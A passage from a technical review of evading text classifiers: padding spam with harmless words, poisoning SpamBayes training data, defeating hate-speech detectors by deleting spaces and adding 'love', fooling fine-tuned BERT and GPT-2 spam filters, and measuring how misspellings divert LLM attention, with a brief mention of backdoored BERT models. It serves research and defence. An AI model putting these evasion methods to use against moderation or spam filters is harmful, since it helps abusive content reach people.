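The word counts above are calculated from the filters' weights, but Lowd and Meek also padded actual spam with up to 100 words per message from the lists their tests had produced. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the logistic regression filter over 99% less. Retraining on padded examples, the only defence they found effective, restored both filters to about their original performance, with or without the attack. This defence works as long as the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. The experiment did not test that condition, because the retrained filters faced words from the same lists.

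### Why poisoning is a different attack

Retraining gives senders another way to attack, since their own messages may end up in the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "evasion" for changing the input to a finished model and "poisoning" for tampering with the model or its data during training. Writers on spam often blur this distinction by also using "Bayesian poisoning" for the insertion of good words.

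In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned the spam filter SpamBayes by sending it messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter's operator correctly labels these messages as spam, so at the next retraining the filter treats every ordinary word in them as evidence of spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from using it. The 1% share understates the effort because the messages were so long. At 2%, they contained more than six times as many tokens as all the other mail combined.

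Inserting good words and poisoning the training data cause opposite errors. Inserted good words help one spam message pass as ham without changing the filter. Poisoning changes the filter so that it mistakes ham for spam, until the user gives up and switches it off. The same padded message can do both, first by getting past the filter and later by entering its training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which common words in the training spam cut a filter's precision from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. The filter had become too quick to label messages as spam. Retraining on padded spam can have a similar effect, because words that legitimate senders also use then count less as signs of ham.

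### Hate speech detectors and the word "love"

Word-count filters are easy to fool with inserted words because their scores are simple sums. Insertion also works on neural networks, which combine words in more complicated ways. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) rebuilt seven published hate speech detectors. Two processed text as sequences of characters and learned from Wikipedia comments, of which 13,590 were personal attacks and 102,274 were ordinary. The other five processed whole words and learned from Twitter posts. They were a logistic regression, an LSTM (a network that processes a text word by word and updates a running summary), and three models that combined a similar word-by-word network with a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of text.

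The researchers appended between 10 and 50 random words to each hateful text in the test data. The words came either from the 1,000 most common words in a large collection of English books, excluding function words such as "the", or from the non-hateful part of the detector's training data. The table gives each detector's F1 score on the hateful class.

| Detector and training data | No words added | Common English words | Words from non-hateful texts | Same words, after training on padded texts |
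|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network on characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Convolutional and recurrent, hateful versus all other posts | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional and recurrent, racist and sexist posts | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional and recurrent, posts about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
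| LSTM, racist and sexist posts | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on words, three classes | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The edits changed only hateful texts, so the number of false alarms stayed the same and F1 fell entirely because the detectors missed more of those texts. Knowing the training data helped the sender only slightly against most detectors, but it nearly halved the LSTM's remaining score.

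Inserting harmless words hardly affected the three-class detector, which sorts posts into hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither. About three quarters of its training posts were in the offensive class. The attack works only if harmless words count towards a class that can outscore the hateful one. Gröndahl and colleagues reason that harmless words are rarely evidence for the offensive class, so adding them did not move hateful posts into it.

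The paper's title refers to a more drastic edit that deletes all the spaces in a text and appends the word "love". This reduced the F1 of every word-reading detector to 0.01 or less, and that of the two character-reading ones from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Most of the drop came from deleting the spaces. Deleting them without adding "love" also reduced the F1 of the word-reading detectors to 0.01 or less, because each text became one long unknown word, and that of the character-reading ones to 0.54 and 0.56.

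The same edit lowered Perspective's scores on nine hostile sentences from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37. Hosseini and colleagues had disguised these sentences with misspellings in 2017. Google had evidently updated the service by the time Gröndahl and colleagues retried the misspellings, and several of the misspelled sentences scored 0.70 or more.

Gröndahl and colleagues attribute these results to a basic flaw in classifiers, which judge a text by whether hateful or harmless material is more prevalent. A text is hateful if it contains any hateful material, just as an insult is still an insult after polite sentences are added to it. They suggest going back to methods such as keyword lists, which look only for signs of hate and ignore everything else.

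Their own tests suggest a drawback of that approach. Perspective scored the sentence "You are great" at 0.03, but at 0.82 after they put a swear word before "great". A detector that ignores harmless context would make this kind of mistake routinely. The surrounding words often separate a friendly use of a swear word from a hostile one, and a sender who inserts harmless words exploits this reliance on context.

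### Crowding out the message

In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) fine-tuned the transformers BERT and GPT-2 on two e-mail collections, Enron and LingSpam, which comes mostly from a mailing list for linguists. They used a separate, simpler classifier to help choose 11 words for Enron and 23 for LingSpam that appeared only in legitimate mail. They then inserted these words at different places in spam, either as a bare list or within sentences.

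When the harmless words came at the beginning of a message, both models missed 100% of the spam in both collections. When the words came after the first sentence, the models missed between 27% and 53%. At the end of an Enron message, the words had little effect, and the models missed 1.5% to 5.4% of the spam, compared with 0.9% to 3.5% without them.

Tang and Li attribute this pattern to early text affecting how a model processes the rest. That would make sense for GPT-2, which reads from left to right, but less sense for BERT, which reads in both directions and showed the same pattern.

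A simpler explanation is that the inserted words push the spam past the models' cut-off. Both models process only the first 32 tokens of each message. The Enron words are mostly surnames and names of computer systems, which a tokenizer tends to split into several pieces, so 11 of them could fill much of that space. Words at the end of a long message would fall past the cut-off and could not affect the verdict. The experiment can't separate this crowding-out from the effect of the words themselves. Replacing the chosen words with neutral filler of the same length would separate the two, as would letting the models process whole messages.

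### Opposing evidence or diluted attention

Even when a transformer processes the whole message, inserted words could change its classification in two ways. They could count as evidence that the message is legitimate, as they do in a word-count filter, or they could take up attention that would otherwise go to the harmful words, an effect known as attention dilution.

The softmax formula makes dilution easy to calculate. Take a message of ten words in which one harmful word has a score of 3 with the summary token's query and the other nine have a score of 0. To keep the sum short, leave out the special tokens. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the harmful word's share of the attention is

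20.1 / (20.1 + 9) = 0.69

Adding twenty more words with a score of 0 changes this to

20.1 / (20.1 + 29) = 0.41

The harmful word and its score have not changed, and its share has fallen only because the shares must add up to 1. The drop is smaller when the word stands out more strongly. With a score of 5 instead of 3, its share would fall only from 0.94 to 0.84.

A smaller share of attention for the harmful word doesn't have to change the verdict, because the verdict depends on the words' value vectors as well as the attention weights used to average them. Suppose, as a simplification, that the summary token's log-odds of spam equal the weighted average of one value per word, minus 1. The harmful word has a value of +8, and the other nine words have a value of 0. The sender then adds twenty words with an attention score of 0, which are either neutral, with a value of 0, or typical of ham,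 with a value of −6.

| Message | Harmful word's attention | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten words | 0.69 | +4.5 | 99% |
| With twenty neutral words | 0.41 | +2.3 | 91% |
| With twenty ham-like words | 0.41 | −0.2 | 46% |

The last two rows have identical attention weights, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block one message and pass the other. A sender using only neutral words would have to add more than 130 to get the message through.

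Other features of a real transformer also limit pure dilution. A harmful word that loses weight in one attention head may keep it in another, and its vector still carries its information to later layers. Normalisation rescales the vectors, which can partly undo a uniform shrinking. But once the first layer has mixed information between positions, inserted words can change the harmful word's vector, and therefore its score and value in later layers. This makes dilution and opposing evidence harder to tell apart.

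Pooling without attention can also dilute evidence, depending on the method. Hotoğlu and colleagues attacked six models by adding ham sentences to spam. One of these, a transformer they trained from scratch, averages its final vectors over all positions, while their convolutional network keeps only the highest value of each feature. Extra neutral words lower an average but can't lower a maximum.

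Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that the representations of mixed messages move towards the cluster of benign texts as the share of harmless words grows, but they show this only in a two-dimensional projection, which does not reliably preserve distances. Either dilution or opposing evidence could cause this movement. The older results suggest that opposing evidence can be enough by itself, because none of the spam filters of 2004 and 2005 or the seven hate speech detectors uses attention, yet insertion defeated most of them. Dilution remains plausible for transformers, and testing it requires recording the attention weights and comparing the effects of neutral and ham-like words.

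### Filters that give no credit for harmless words

If insertion works by adding negative weights to a sum, one remedy is to forbid negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) does this by resetting any weight that falls below zero to zero after each training step. A logistic regression trained this way classifies a message as spam if the weights of the words present add up to at least a fixed threshold, and as ham otherwise. Words typical of ham end up with a weight of zero. They help set the threshold during training, but adding them to a message doesn't change its score in the finished filter. The sixteen words at −0.25 from the opening example would each contribute 0.

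Fleshman and colleagues tested the idea on two public collections of 37,822 and 75,419 e-mails, from 2006 and 2007. They assumed the worst case, a sender who knows every weight in the filter and picks the words that count most toward legitimate mail. The error rates in the table are derived from their reported precision and recall, and are for ordinary mail with no attack.

| | 2006, normal filter | 2006, no negative weights | 2007, normal filter | 2007, no negative weights |
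|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added words that get all spam through | 7 | none exist | 4 | none exist |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% |
| Share of spam missed | 0.7% | 18.0% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Share of blocked mail that is legitimate | 2.6% | 8.8% | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The constrained filter fully protects against added words, but it is less accurate when there is no attack. On the 2006 mail, it missed 18% of ordinary spam, about 25 times as much as the normal filter. It also blocked more legitimate mail, because the harmless words in a colleague's message can no longer offset several spam-like ones. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a filter under constant attack, since the normal filter then catches nothing. They also propose running both filters and switching to the constrained one when there are signs of an attack.

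The guarantee covers only added words, so a sender can still remove evidence by putting a look-alike character inside a spam word. The constrained filter may even be more vulnerable to look-alikes than an unconstrained one, because it relies entirely on recognising spam words.

The method also extends to neural networks, with some complications. When Fleshman and colleagues applied it to a network that detects malicious software, 0.6% of the malicious files still evaded detection after they added harmless data, although the expected figure was zero. The network reads inputs of a fixed length and fills the unused space in short files with a padding symbol. It had learned to treat this symbol as slightly suspicious, so the added data lowered the score by displacing padding, which is another case of crowding-out.

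Every attention head in a transformer has the same problem. Softmax gives each inserted word some weight and takes that weight from the others, so a neutral word could still lower the average even if every value in the network were zero or positive. Fleshman and colleagues found a related problem with softmax at the output of networks that choose between several classes. The probability of "cat" can fall close to zero while the network's score for "cat" stays the same, as long as its score for "potato" keeps rising. They replaced that softmax with a separate yes-or-no score for each class. This is much harder to do inside a transformer, where words exchange information partly through softmax.

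## Ways to measure a shift in attention

A model's attention weights before and after an edit are hard to compare, because the edit usually changes the number of tokens.

### Lining up the words

Suppose a classifier's summary token gives the four words of "claim free tickets today" attention weights of 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, leaving out the special tokens. The sender then replaces the first "e" in "free" with its Cyrillic look-alike, which splits the word into three tokens. The weights are now 0.15 for "claim", 0.10 for each piece of "free", 0.35 for "tickets" and 0.20 for "today".

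A program that compared the two lists position by position would match the second piece of "free" with "tickets" and the third with "today". It would calculate that 60% of the attention had moved, when the correct figure is 30%.

The usual fix is to compare attention between words instead of tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) did this because BERT's tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data. They added up the weights going to a split word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so each word's outgoing attention still adds up to 1.

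| | claim | free | tickets | today | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| After, by token | 0.15 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| After, by word | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

Adding up the attention on a word's pieces can raise the word's total just because it was split. If a model spread its attention evenly over four whole words, each would get 0.25. If one of them were then split into three pieces, that word would get 0.50, only because it would fill three of the six positions.

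Some experiments need a match for every token. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, wanted to impose the attention pattern of an original text on a misspelled version. They used a text-comparison program to match each token of the misspelled version to one in the original. If an original token matches K pieces, copying its score to all of them counts it K times, so they subtracted log K from each copy. Softmax raises e to the power of the score, and e^(s − log K) equals e^s / K, so the K copies together count as much as the original token. Without the correction, the 0.60 for "free" would grow to 0.82 across its three pieces. In their data, the altered tokens' share of attention was 0.079 in the original text, 0.089 with the corrected copy and 0.145 with the uncorrected one.

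Inserted words have no counterpart in the original message, so the two sets of attention weights can't be compared directly. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) handles a similar problem when it compares a model's attention with that of a "teacher" that can also see a worked solution. The method adds up the weight on the extra positions, ρ, and divides every other weight by 1 − ρ, so that the weights on the shared positions again add up to 1. In the dilution example from the previous section, twenty neutral words took 0.41 of the attention, and the harmful word's share fell from 0.69 to 0.41. Dividing the harmful word's share by 0.59 gives 0.69 again, so the insertion had not changed how the model weighted the original words against one another. A different result would mean that the insertion had done more than dilute the attention.

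In one experiment in *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using only edits that keep the number of tokens the same, such as replacing or shuffling whole tokens. That excludes most look-alike edits and all insertions.

### Choosing a layer, a head and a reading position

A researcher also has to decide which rows of weights to use from BERT's 144 heads. The summary token's row in the last layer is an obvious choice because the classifier bases its output on that token. But by that layer, attention has mixed the words' vectors, so a weight on the position of "tickets" applies to a vector that also carries information from other words. Weights in the first layer apply to single words, but eleven more layers follow before the classifier produces its output.

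Averaging over heads gives one row instead of twelve, but it can hide a shift. If one head's weight on a word falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while another's rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the average of the two stays at 0.5. If a researcher checks all 144 heads separately, some will probably show a large shift by chance. Choosing the heads on one set of messages and measuring the shift on another reduces this risk.

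### Turning the weights into one number

The simplest measure is the mean attention per token in the final layer:

ā(t) = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(t)

Here H is the number of heads and Aₕ(t) is the weight that head h gives to token t. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to choose which tokens to alter in fraudulent text messages. The paper's formula does not specify which position the attention comes from, and a study of a classifier's verdict would normally use the summary token. The measure also depends heavily on how the tokenizer splits words. In the example, the attention per token for "free" falls from 0.60 to 0.10, while the word's total attention only halves.

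Zhu and colleagues use the diversion ratio, the fraction of attention that falls on altered tokens:

D = Σ A(t), summed over the altered tokens t

They average it over all the attention layers. In the example, D is 0.30 for the pieces of "free". The whole word had 0.60 before the edit, so the other words gained attention. D does not include this earlier value. It should also be compared with the altered tokens' share of the text, as Zhu and colleagues do. The pieces of "free" make up half of the tokens but get less than a third of the attention. For inserted words the earlier value is always zero, so D rises whatever the words are.

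Attention entropy measures how widely a row of weights is spread:

Ĥ = −Σ p log p / log n

The sum runs over the n weights in the row. Dividing by log n, the entropy of an even spread, puts the result between 0 and 1. The shift is the value after the edit minus the value before, so a positive number means attention has become more diffuse. Chan and colleagues studied models that read from left to right, in which early positions have fewer tokens to attend to. They therefore divided each row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of tokens available to it, then averaged over the rows.

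In the example, entropy rises by 0.18 when measured by word and by 0.14 when measured by token. In the token version, splitting "free" into three pieces raises the sum by dividing the word's weight, but it also raises the divisor by increasing n from 4 to 6. Neither version shows which words gained or lost attention. If "claim" and "free" swapped weights, entropy would stay at 0.79 even though half of the attention had moved.

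Total variation distance does register such an exchange:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The differences for the four words are 0.05, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which add up to 0.60. Half of that, 0.30, is the amount of attention that moved between words. The sum is halved because it counts each shift twice, as a loss for one word and a gain for another. The distance would be the same if "free" had gained 0.30 instead of losing it, so the change for each word has to be reported too.

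*Attention is not Explanation* (2019) uses total variation distance for changes in a model's output. For a two-class filter, this equals the change in the probability of spam. To compare rows of attention weights, the paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

In this formula, m is the average of the two rows, and KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p log(p/m). The divergence for the example is 0.047, and the maximum is log 2, or 0.69. It is hard to tell from this number whether the shift is large. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) therefore calculates a reference value, the divergence between two models with the same structure, size and training data but slight differences in how they were trained. A study of evasion could use the divergence caused by a harmless edit as its reference value.

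A researcher can also count positions instead of adding up weights. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined models with a backdoor, meaning models trained to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger word appears. A head has a focus on token t if, in enough sentences, more than a set fraction of the positions give t their largest weight. The fraction was between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the data and the type of head. The focus has drifted if it moves to the trigger word when that word is added to the sentence. The count misses any shift that leaves the largest weight where it was, such as a drop in that weight from 0.60 to 0.40 with no other word above 0.30.

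Lyu and colleagues also found that entropy fell in the drifting heads. They had selected those heads because their focus had moved to a single token, so the selection probably accounts for some of the fall.

### Attention that goes to the separator

The example left out the special tokens, which get a lot of weight in real models. Clark and colleagues found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator. If attention were spread evenly, a token that appears twice in a text of 128 tokens would get 1/64. Researchers call a token that draws this much attention an attention sink. They can keep it in the row, or remove it and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

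The choice can reverse a result. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, asked which of two heads was more similar to a third, using ten pretrained models. Between 17% and 47% of the answers changed when they removed the sink. They give an example with three rows of weights, called p, q and r, which each cover the sink and two other tokens:

| | p | q | r |
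|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| First other token | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Second other token | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With the sink included, r is closer to p than q is, at a total variation distance of 0.06 compared with 0.20. Without the sink, p and q are identical, because both divide the remaining attention 4 to 1, and r is 0.60 away from both.

Entropy has the same problem. Papamichalis and Ruane split it into two parts, writing s for the sink's share and π for the rescaled row without the sink:

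H(p) = H(s, 1 − s) + (1 − s) H(π)

Suppose the separator took 50% of the attention before "free" was edited and 80% afterwards, with the rest divided among the four words as in the table. Entropy over all the positions would fall from 0.77 to 0.48, which would look like attention becoming more focused, even though entropy among the four words rose from 0.79 to 0.96. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting the sink's share and the entropy of the rest as separate numbers. Both matter here, because "free" would lose half its share of the rescaled weights, while its actual weight would fall from 0.30 to 0.06.

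### Measures that use vector sizes or gradients

All of these measures treat an attention weight as if it showed how much a token contributes. But a head multiplies each weight by a vector, which may be tiny. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of the product, ‖α f(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's final transformation. In BERT, tested on 992 Wikipedia passages, the separator contributed little by this measure, and its vector tended to be shorter in heads that gave it more weight.

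Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words tend to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75). The rare tokens that a look-alike character produces might therefore contribute more than their attention weights suggest, although the study did not test altered text. Vector length also does not measure direction, so a vector that pushes the verdict towards spam gets the same score as an equally long one that pushes it towards ham.

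Gradients bring in the verdict. The gradient of the model's score with respect to an attention weight indicates how much the score would change if that weight rose slightly. Clark and colleagues used a related gradient, that of BERT's error in predicting hidden words, and found that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator would hardly have affected the output. Grad-SAM, one of the methods that Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, compare, multiplies each weight by its gradient, averages the products over heads and layers, and adds them up over a word's pieces. Lyu and colleagues use a variant that scales a head's weights up from zero to their actual values and accumulates the gradients along the way:

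Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα

F is the model's output, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and α is now the scaling factor. Accumulating the gradients helps when a model is already so certain that the gradient at the actual weights is close to zero.

Attention weights also miss the information that bypasses attention when a layer adds its input back to its output. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout to account for this information. In the version Tuck and Verma use, rollout averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result half and half with a table in which every position attends only to itself. It then multiplies the tables of all the layers together. The product estimates how much of each input token reaches each final position. Rollout still ignores vector sizes, and the half-and-half mix is an assumption.

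### Controls

Almost any edit moves some attention, so a study should compare the shift after a successful evasion with the shift after random edits made at the same rate. Chan and colleagues did this for an attack that uses gradients to choose damaging replacement tokens. Their control texts had random tokens in the positions the attack had changed. The attack disrupted the models more than the control did, and since the number and position of the edits were the same, the difference must come from the choice of replacement. With look-alikes, the random edits should also produce about as many extra tokens as the deliberate ones.

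Choosing words at random can also test the measure itself. Tuck and Verma hid 20 words in a text, one at a time, and recorded how far the model's representation of the text moved. When they used attention rollout to pick important words, the representation moved about 1.91 times as far for texts altered to fool the model as for normal texts. When they picked words at random, the ratio was 1.88, which suggests that using attention rollout did little to identify the vulnerable words.

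Padding the original text with harmless words until it is as long as the edited text separates the effect of the edit from the effect of added length. Zhu and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 500 maths problems that averaged 59 tokens, or 62 after they introduced typing errors. For a control version, they added neutral words until it also averaged 62 tokens.

| Version of the problems | Tokens | Correct answers |
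|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Letters replaced by neighbouring keys | 62 | 64.2% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 62 | 68.2% |

Padding alone accounts for 3.2 of the 5.2 points lost to the wrong keys, and it did more damage than swapping letters. This test is therefore weak evidence that splitting words matters more than length, and Zhu and colleagues instead estimate the effect of splitting from a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases. Studies of benign insertion also need a padding control, which Tang and Li's spam experiment lacked.

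Finally, a study needs to include edits that failed to change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues compare altered questions that the model went on to get wrong with altered questions that it still answered correctly. Tuck and Verma kept only the altered texts that had fooled the model, so their data cannot show whether a signal marks successful attacks or altered text in general. A fair comparison also matches successful and failed edits on the number of altered words and the original score margin. Attack programs usually stop as soon as the verdict changes, so failed attempts tend to contain more edits, and messages that started with a small margin are easier to flip.

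## How attention moves after characters are changed or words are added

The most detailed measurements of how these edits shift attention come from studies of language models that answer questions. Zhu and colleagues, whose padded maths problems appeared in the previous section, and Chan and colleagues both recorded attention before and after altering a text. Neither group tested a spam or toxicity classifier, so applying their results to filters is an inference.

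### Altered letters draw attention and filler does not

Zhu and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA contains questions about how to do everyday physical tasks, HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and GSM8K contains school maths problems. They replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, swapped adjacent letters, or inserted filler words, at rates of 5% to 30%. They then calculated the diversion ratio, the share of attention that falls on altered tokens. The table gives results at a rate of 20%.

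| Model | Diversion ratio, wrong keys | Diversion ratio, swapped letters | Maths accuracy, original | Maths accuracy, swapped letters | Maths accuracy, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.118 | 0.148 | 69.8% | 16.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.146 | 0.181 | 39.7% | 7.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.215 | 0.263 | 80.4% | 34.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.367 | 0.451 | 84.5% | 33.8% | 84.2% |

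Filler words received less than 2.5% of attention at every rate. On the four benchmarks, at rates of 5%, 20% and 30%, they never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 1.6 points. The padding control in the previous section lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, so filler may not be completely harmless, but its effect is small compared with that of misspellings.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragments attract more attention than their share of the text, and their token counts roughly support this. At the 20% rate, wrong keys introduced new tokens equal to about 10% of the original length, averaged over the four tokenizers, while altered tokens drew between 12% and 37% of attention. The excess is clear for Qwen and slight for Llama. Filler at the 30% rate added tokens equal to about 5% of the original length and drew less than half that percentage of attention.

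In Llama, the diversion of attention is strongest in layers 11 to 15 and in the last three of its 32 layers, on all four benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues show one maths problem that grew from 48 to 63 tokens after a few typos. Fragments received 67% of the attention in layers 12 to 15, and the model answered 4 instead of 14. They chose this example to illustrate a failure, and the averages in the table are much lower.

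A model whose attention moves more does not necessarily make more mistakes. With swapped letters, Llama had the lowest diversion ratio of the four models but lost 76% of its correct maths answers, while Qwen's ratio was three times as high and it lost 60%. Llama's attention also shifted more on BoolQ than on the maths problems, yet its BoolQ accuracy fell only from 83% to 67%. A passage often contains several clues to a yes-or-no answer, whereas a number in a maths problem usually appears once.

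Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation on maths problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. They swapped letters either in the part needed for the solution or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Attention moved to the fragments in both cases. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the needed part and by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, when they were in the irrelevant sentence.

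### Splitting a word is only part of the damage

Researchers can separate the effect of wrong letters from the effect of extra tokens by splitting words without changing their spelling.

*Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on the same text with the words split at random places. Llama-3.1-8B lost 19.2 points on BoolQ, 12.6 on PIQA and 14.2 on HellaSwag, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only 5 to 6 points on each. Unusual splits can therefore hurt performance without any misspelling, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

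Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, split maths problems into single characters. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell 13 points, from 82.8% to 69.6%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the same Llama model lost 16 points on maths when only 5% of words had swapped letters. The two groups used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but misspelling a few words seems to reduce accuracy about as much as splitting every word in the problem.

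The effect of a misspelling also depends on which fragments it produces. Zhu and colleagues tested a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, on texts with the errors that scanning software makes when it confuses characters. At a rate of 20%, these errors split words far more than swapped letters did at 10%, but the model still solved 93% of the maths problems, compared with 95% of the unaltered ones and 79% of those with swapped letters. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop with scanning errors to fragments that the model has often seen before. Each figure is based on 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

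This bears on look-alike characters because scanning errors also replace characters with ones of similar shape. A zero in place of an "o" may leave pieces that a large model knows from its training data. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word more often leaves pieces the model has rarely seen, so the swapped letters are probably the better guide for Cyrillic look-alikes.

### Attention can rebuild a broken word

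Attention to fragments can still be useful. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split correctly spelled text into characters and compared the vectors inside the model with whole-word embeddings. They counted a word as recovered if its embedding was among the five closest to the vector at any character. Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of the words and lost 3.5 to 7.8 points of accuracy on four question sets. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% and lost more than 30 points on each set.

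The recovery score alone does not explain robustness, since Qwen2.5-7B recovered only about half the words yet lost less than 10 points. So the researchers also intervened in the models. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the recovered word's direction from the vectors in early layers. Accuracy and the number of recovered words both fell when they stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another in early layers. Blocking the same attention in later layers had much less effect.

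The model appears to use early attention to reassemble the word. Some of the attention counted in the diversion ratio may therefore serve this purpose rather than reflect distraction, so a high ratio could mean either that the model is handling the altered text or that it is failing to.

Another test by Zhu and colleagues fits this view. They scaled down attention to tokens whose vectors were far from the average, which they expected to include the fragments. Accuracy fell, by up to 31 points on the maths problems. However, intact tokens can also have unusual vectors, so some of the loss may come from reduced attention to them.

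### Restoring attention and content separately

A misspelling changes both what the tokens contain and where attention goes, and a before-and-after comparison can't show which change causes the errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore restored the original token contents and the original attention, first separately and then together. They used the same four models and gave each one 100 maths problems with 10% of the words misspelled by swapped letters.

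They first ran the original problem and saved the attention scores of every head in every layer, before softmax turns them into weights. To restore attention, they ran the misspelled problem with the saved scores in place of the model's own, using the token matching and the correction for extra pieces described in the previous section. The matching worked for 99.3% of positions, and the share of attention on the altered tokens fell from 0.121 to near its level in the original problem. To restore content, they replaced each token's embedding with that of its match, so every fragment of a broken word started with the embedding of a word from the original problem.

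| What the researchers restored | Effect on maths accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention only | Significantly worse in three of the four models |
| Content only | Significantly better in one model |
| Both | Recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models; no significant recovery in the fourth |

In every model, restoring both had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. In an earlier, cruder test, the researchers replaced about three embeddings per problem in the Llama model. This raised accuracy from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on the original problems, recovering 26% of the loss.

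An invented example, again using the message "claim free tickets today", shows how the two can depend on each other. The filter's score is the attention weight on "free" multiplied by the word's value, and the other words have a value of 0. The filter blocks any message that scores above 3. When "free" is intact, it has a value of +8 and an attention weight of 0.60. After a look-alike character breaks it up, the fragments have a value of −2 and a total attention weight of 0.30.

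| Attention | Content | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.60 × 8 = 4.8 | Block |
| Shifted | Fragments | 0.30 × −2 = −0.6 | Pass |
| Original | Fragments | 0.60 × −2 = −1.2 | Pass |
| Shifted | Original | 0.30 × 8 = 2.4 | Pass |

Restoring the attention alone makes the score worse, because the filter gives more weight to a misleading value. Restoring the content alone recovers most of the score but leaves it below the threshold. Only restoring both recovers the original classification.

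The example assumes that the fragments are misleading. If their value were 0, attention on them would make no difference. Three real models got worse, which suggests that fragments often are misleading, as a damaged number in a maths problem might be. Another possible reason is that the imposed pattern kept the models from combining information from the pieces of a word to rebuild it.

These results show that the shift in attention is a partial cause of the wrong answers. Imposing the original attention pattern made a difference, so the shift is more than a side effect of the misspelling, but it did not fix the answers. The effect of the shift also depends on what the tokens contain. A large shift therefore does not prove that an edit worked by distracting the model, and restoring the original attention is not a promising defence by itself.

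The evidence covers one type of error at one rate on one benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also ran the test on BoolQ, but misspellings lowered scores there by only 4 to 10 points, too little to divide up reliably. On the main benchmark, 29% to 55% of the loss remained in the three models that improved, even with both restored. Part of the remaining loss may come from the method, because the repaired text kept its extra tokens and repeated a word's embedding across its fragments.

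### Spread-out attention and important heads

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, studied how widely attention spreads, rather than how much of it goes to altered tokens, in ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers inserted a random character into an important word of the definition and used a correctly spelled version with the same number of tokens for comparison.

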